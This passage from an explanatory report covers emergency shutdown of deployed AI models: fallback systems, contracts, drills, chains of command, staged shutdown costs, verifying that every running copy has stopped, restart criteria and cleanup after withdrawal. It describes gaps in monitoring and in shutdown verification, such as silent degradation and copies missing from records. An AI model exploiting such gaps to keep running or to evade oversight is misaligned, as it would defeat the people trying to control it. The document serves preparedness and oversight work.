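A proposal called *safe fallback* would require companies that provide AI for important work to keep a weaker, more trustworthy system ready and to test the switch in advance. If the electricity company's model proved dangerous, for example, the provider would immediately send the company's requests to an older model, with the instructions rewritten to suit it. Human analysts would watch the network more closely until the engineers had repaired the newer model and the provider had switched back to it. For some tasks, the fallback would be ordinary software or people.

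Hospitals keep backup generators for similar reasons, but a generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, whereas a weaker model doesn't give the same answers as a stronger one. The argument for making safe fallback compulsory is that a provider would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe, so it will probably spend too little on being able to stop.

The weaker model may also have the same flaw. An older Anthropic model, for example, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model could behave the same way. A provider should therefore try the reported attack on the fallback before moving anyone to it. Customers who can't tolerate any interruption need a second fallback from a different developer.

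Even a sound fallback can be overloaded. If an older model normally handles a tenth of the traffic, it needs roughly ten times as many chips to handle all of it. Stopping the newer model frees chips, but engineers need time to load the older one onto them. Customers who plan to switch to a rival may find it overloaded too if thousands of other companies switch at the same time.

An untested fallback can fail without anyone noticing. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. Monitoring that only checks whether the service is available will not detect this. A hospital that has just switched to an older model is especially exposed, because its staff may be relieved that the tool is working again and not check how well it sorts. Carlucci and colleagues note that replacing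 a model overnight can also leave the monitoring calibrated to the old one. They are discussing upgrades, but a sudden downgrade could presumably cause the same problem.

Moving users to another model can fail in more obvious ways. O'Brien and colleagues note that some prompts may be too long for a replacement model that can read less text at once. Automatic redirection may also miss some customers. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, new sessions moved to another Claude model, but programs that requested Fable 5 by name got errors, according to Claude Marketplaces.

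### Contracts and drills

A provider that has promised an uninterrupted service may hesitate to stop it. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows only about 43 minutes of interruption in 30 days, so almost any safety suspension would break it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exempting exceptional safety measures from such promises, because a developer might otherwise restore a dangerous model to avoid breaching its contracts. They also recommend that developers calculate the cost of refunds before deployment.

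Many contracts already let the supplier interrupt service. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide for businesses, says that most AI contracts don't guarantee 100% uptime. It quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend the service if the law prohibits it or if providing it would become materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts "no liability" for the consequences. Those grounds cover a supplier that obeys a government order. A supplier that might act on its own finding should have its contracts name a serious safety risk as a ground for suspension, because it could otherwise have to spend the first hours of an emergency consulting lawyers.

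The guide advises customers to negotiate remedies for suspensions, but a supplier that owes damages for every interruption has another reason to keep a risky system running. A fair compromise would be for the supplier to refund the fees for the lost time and owe nothing more, provided it can show the finding that led it to suspend the system. Without that condition, it could pass off an ordinary breakdown as a safety measure. Customers would have to bear their other losses, although NEPIC notes that some insurance policies pay for interruptions even when there has been no cyberattack.

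Contracts can also require critical customers to have a backup. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a customer may agree to this and then build a backup that doesn't work. The provider should therefore ask for the results of a test of the backup.

The easiest test to run is a tabletop simulation, in which staff talk through an invented emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that developers, compute providers and government agencies hold these regularly. A simulation can show that two managers each expect the other to give the order, but it can't show whether the older model can handle the traffic. The provider has to test that with real traffic, perhaps starting with 5% of its business customers for an hour and increasing the share in later drills. Each drill should record how long the switch took, how many requests failed and which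 critical customers couldn't be reached by phone.

### Who decides, and who hears first

Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical developer's chain of command from published safety frameworks, other company documents and laws. They found someone with the authority to widen a model's deployment, but no named person with the authority to narrow it. Companies may have given someone that authority without announcing it. If they haven't, a shutdown order may come too late. One failure the paper analyses is a correct shutdown decision that takes too long to get through the company's own procedures.

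At Toyota, any production line worker can pause the line by pulling a cord. O'Brien and colleagues offer this as one model for sharing authority, but if any employee could stop an AI system, one mistake could cut off every hospital that uses it. They also suggest a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for a shutdown. A company could let anyone on duty restrict a suspicious account, let the duty manager suspend the model, and leave permanent withdrawal to senior managers. Software should act alone where people would be too slow, as in 2012, when a software fault lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

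Another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios illustrates why automatic limits need careful design. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers have nothing to do with the questions. The service is set to cut off everyone except approved customers once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But software receives most of the answers, and people see only about a tenth of the bad ones, so users can mark at most 1.5% of the total. The limit takes effect only when about 30% of answers are bad, which may be an hour later.

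The approved customers stay connected but still get irrelevant answers. By five o'clock the team has established that the cause is a fault in the service itself. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to tell safety-critical customers about a shutdown first. Individual subscribers may need only an email and a public notice. Developers should usually cut customers off in the reverse order, because critical customers need the most time and anonymous users are harder to check. They also need an up-to-date contact list, because a developer that sells its model through other software companies may not know that a hospital is using it.

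The first notices should state when the model will stop and what to use instead, but not how the attack works, since an attacker may hold one of the accounts notified. People attached to a chatbot would be better off having their access reduced gradually, but an emergency rarely allows this.

### From first alarm to full stop

Suppose a provider serves 50 critical customers (hospitals and power companies), 4,000 other businesses and six million individual users. All figures here are invented. Each hour without the model or a fallback would cost the individual users $400,000 in total, the businesses $1.5 million and the critical customers $100,000, and would put patients in danger. Prepared fallbacks would cut the losses of the businesses and critical customers by four-fifths. 90% of the misuse comes from individual accounts, 9% from businesses and 1% from critical customers.

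| Hour | What happens | Customers' losses over the next hour | Misuse still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring raises an alarm, and staff try to establish whether it is false. | None | 100% |
| 1 | They can't show that it is false, so the duty manager closes all individual accounts. Staff phone the critical customers, and testers try the attack on an older model. | $0.4 million | 10% |
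| 2 | The older model resists the attack. Engineers load it onto the chips that had served individual users. | $0.4 million | 10% |
| 3 | The provider moves businesses to the older model. Half of their programs switch automatically, and the rest get errors. | $1.3 million | 1% |
| 4 | Support staff help the other businesses to change their programs. | $1.3 million | 1% |
| 5 | Critical customers switch to their fallbacks, and every host stops the risky model. | $0.72 million | None |

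The critical customers keep the model until hour 5 because the slowest of them, an electricity company, needs four hours to bring in extra analysts. The hospital group's nurses need only two hours, so they are ready when the group's tool stops. At the rates in the earlier example, the nurses can keep waits within the four-hour limit until hour 15. If the provider cut the hospital group off at hour 1 without warning, waits would reach the limit at hour 8.

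Customers lose about $4.1 million over the six hours. More than a third of that comes from the business programs that didn't switch automatically. If a drill had exposed the problem and the businesses had fixed it, they would have saved $1.2 million.

The provider could instead have stopped the model for everyone at hour 1 and started the fallbacks as they became ready. That would have cost customers about $7.4 million, $3.3 million more than the staged stop. But the staged stop left 10% of the misuse possible for two extra hours and 1% for another two, equivalent to leaving the whole service open for 13 minutes.

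If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the risk is spread evenly over time, the expected cost of those 13 minutes exceeds $3.3 million when the chance of disaster over 30 days is above about 1%. The staged stop is clearly better at the 0.1% used in earlier examples, but at 5% the provider should stop everyone at once. It should also lean towards an immediate stop if the method of attack is spreading online, because the first few hours would then be more dangerous than average.

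### Checking that every copy has stopped

After ordering the shutdown at hour 5, the provider still needs to confirm that the hosts have obeyed. Copies of the model may be running in the developer's own data centres, in other companies' clouds, on a customer's private network or on machines that staff use for testing. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers record who has access to the weights and where each model runs. Partners that hold the weights should also have to comply when the developer decides to stop. If the records list 412 running copies and the hosts confirm that 409 have stopped, the provider should assume that the other three are still running until someone confirms that they have stopped.

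A regulator has few ways to confirm this independently. *Beyond Training* explains that the location records available from AI services show where the service received and routed a request, such as a region, but not which machine answered it. Some hardware can produce an *attestation*, a cryptographic statement of what software it is running, but the services in the survey don't offer this for their models. Even if they did, an attestation would only confirm what a known machine was running, so it couldn't reveal a machine missing from the list.

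For now, the regulator has to combine weaker kinds of evidence. It can ask each host for a signed statement, send test requests to every known address and check that recorded usage and billing have fallen to zero. These checks could miss a copy that only the developer's staff use, so an inspector would also need the developer's internal logs. If a host doesn't respond, the company that supplies its computers may be able to cut off its access to them.

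### Deciding whether to restart

While the model is off, investigators should find out what went wrong and why nobody caught it sooner. The paper on emergency preparedness in China recommends blameless reviews, because the people closest to an incident are more honest when they don't expect to be punished. O'Brien and colleagues suggest including outsiders, possibly even competitors, since they understand the technology.

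O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. Carlucci and colleagues say that a company that suffered losses because its safeguards were too weak for the system must first audit what the system did and repair the harm. It must then test its safeguards against the abilities the model has shown, because the original safeguards may have been adequate only for the model the developer thought it had.

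The provider and the regulator could agree on conditions like these before an emergency:

- Investigators can explain the fault and reproduce it in the old version.
- Outside testers have tried to get around the repair for an agreed period and failed.
- When testers repeat the original attack, the monitoring detects it.
- The hosts have stopped the repaired version within the time limit in a drill.
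- A named person who isn't responsible for the product's revenue has approved the restart.

Restoring the critical customers first, as the US government did with Mythos 5, is risky because they would also suffer most from a second shutdown if the repair failed. If the hospital's fallback is keeping waits under four hours, the hospital can stay on it while less vulnerable businesses try the repaired model. If the hospital's backlog is growing, it should be among the first to return.

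Some faults cannot be reliably repaired. The provider should therefore set a date for deciding whether to retire the model, so that customers know whether to treat their fallback as temporary or look for a permanent replacement.

### What remains after a withdrawal

Withdrawing a system doesn't undo its effects on the organisations that used it. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) sorts the remaining effects into six categories: damaged trust, responsibility that nobody has accepted, lost skills, contaminated data, routines still built around the system, and lasting harm to particular people.

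The better documented of Frimpong's two cases is Dutch. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority flagged possible fraud in childcare benefit claims with a self-learning system that counted dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The inquiry also condemned the agency's conduct, so the algorithm wasn't the only cause. The case supports planning for the aftermath of a withdrawal, but it gives no reason to delay one, because leaving the system on would have added victims.

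The evidence from Amazon is much weaker. Between 2014 and 2017, the company developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, but abandoned it after the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Frimpong uses the case to suggest that such a tool could have a lasting effect on recruiters' habits, but acknowledges that no independent account shows this happened at Amazon.

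The hospital group's cleanup depends on the fault. If outsiders could get attack code from the model but it sorted referrals correctly, the group has no reason to recheck the referrals. If the model sorted them badly, patients' records still contain its urgency labels, and a new model trained on those records could learn the same mistakes. At 40 referrals an hour, the model makes 28,800 decisions in a 30-day month. Nurses who can each sort four an hour would need 7,200 hours of work to recheck them all, so they should start with patients the model labelled non-urgent who are still waiting.

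Frimpong tests for lost skills by asking whether staff could do the job competently today without the system. The group may need to retrain nurses it reassigns to referrals, because reassignment doesn't restore judgement they have lost through lack of practice. It should also check its procedures for steps that depend on the model's answer, such as a rule that a doctor reviews only the referrals the model marks as urgent.

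Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawing an AI system. One of the first steps is to preserve the system's outputs and decision logs. Later steps include giving people a way to challenge past decisions and naming an officer responsible for the remaining problems.

Frimpong doubts that many organisations would adopt the protocol voluntarily, because it asks them to produce evidence that others could use against them, while competitors who skip it avoid that risk. Large customers could require the protocol in their contracts, or regulators could make it a condition of a licence. Frimpong also recommends some legal protection for honest reporting, as aviation has. That protection should have limits. For example, a hospital shouldn't be punished for reporting its mistakes candidly, but patients harmed by them should still be able to claim compensation.
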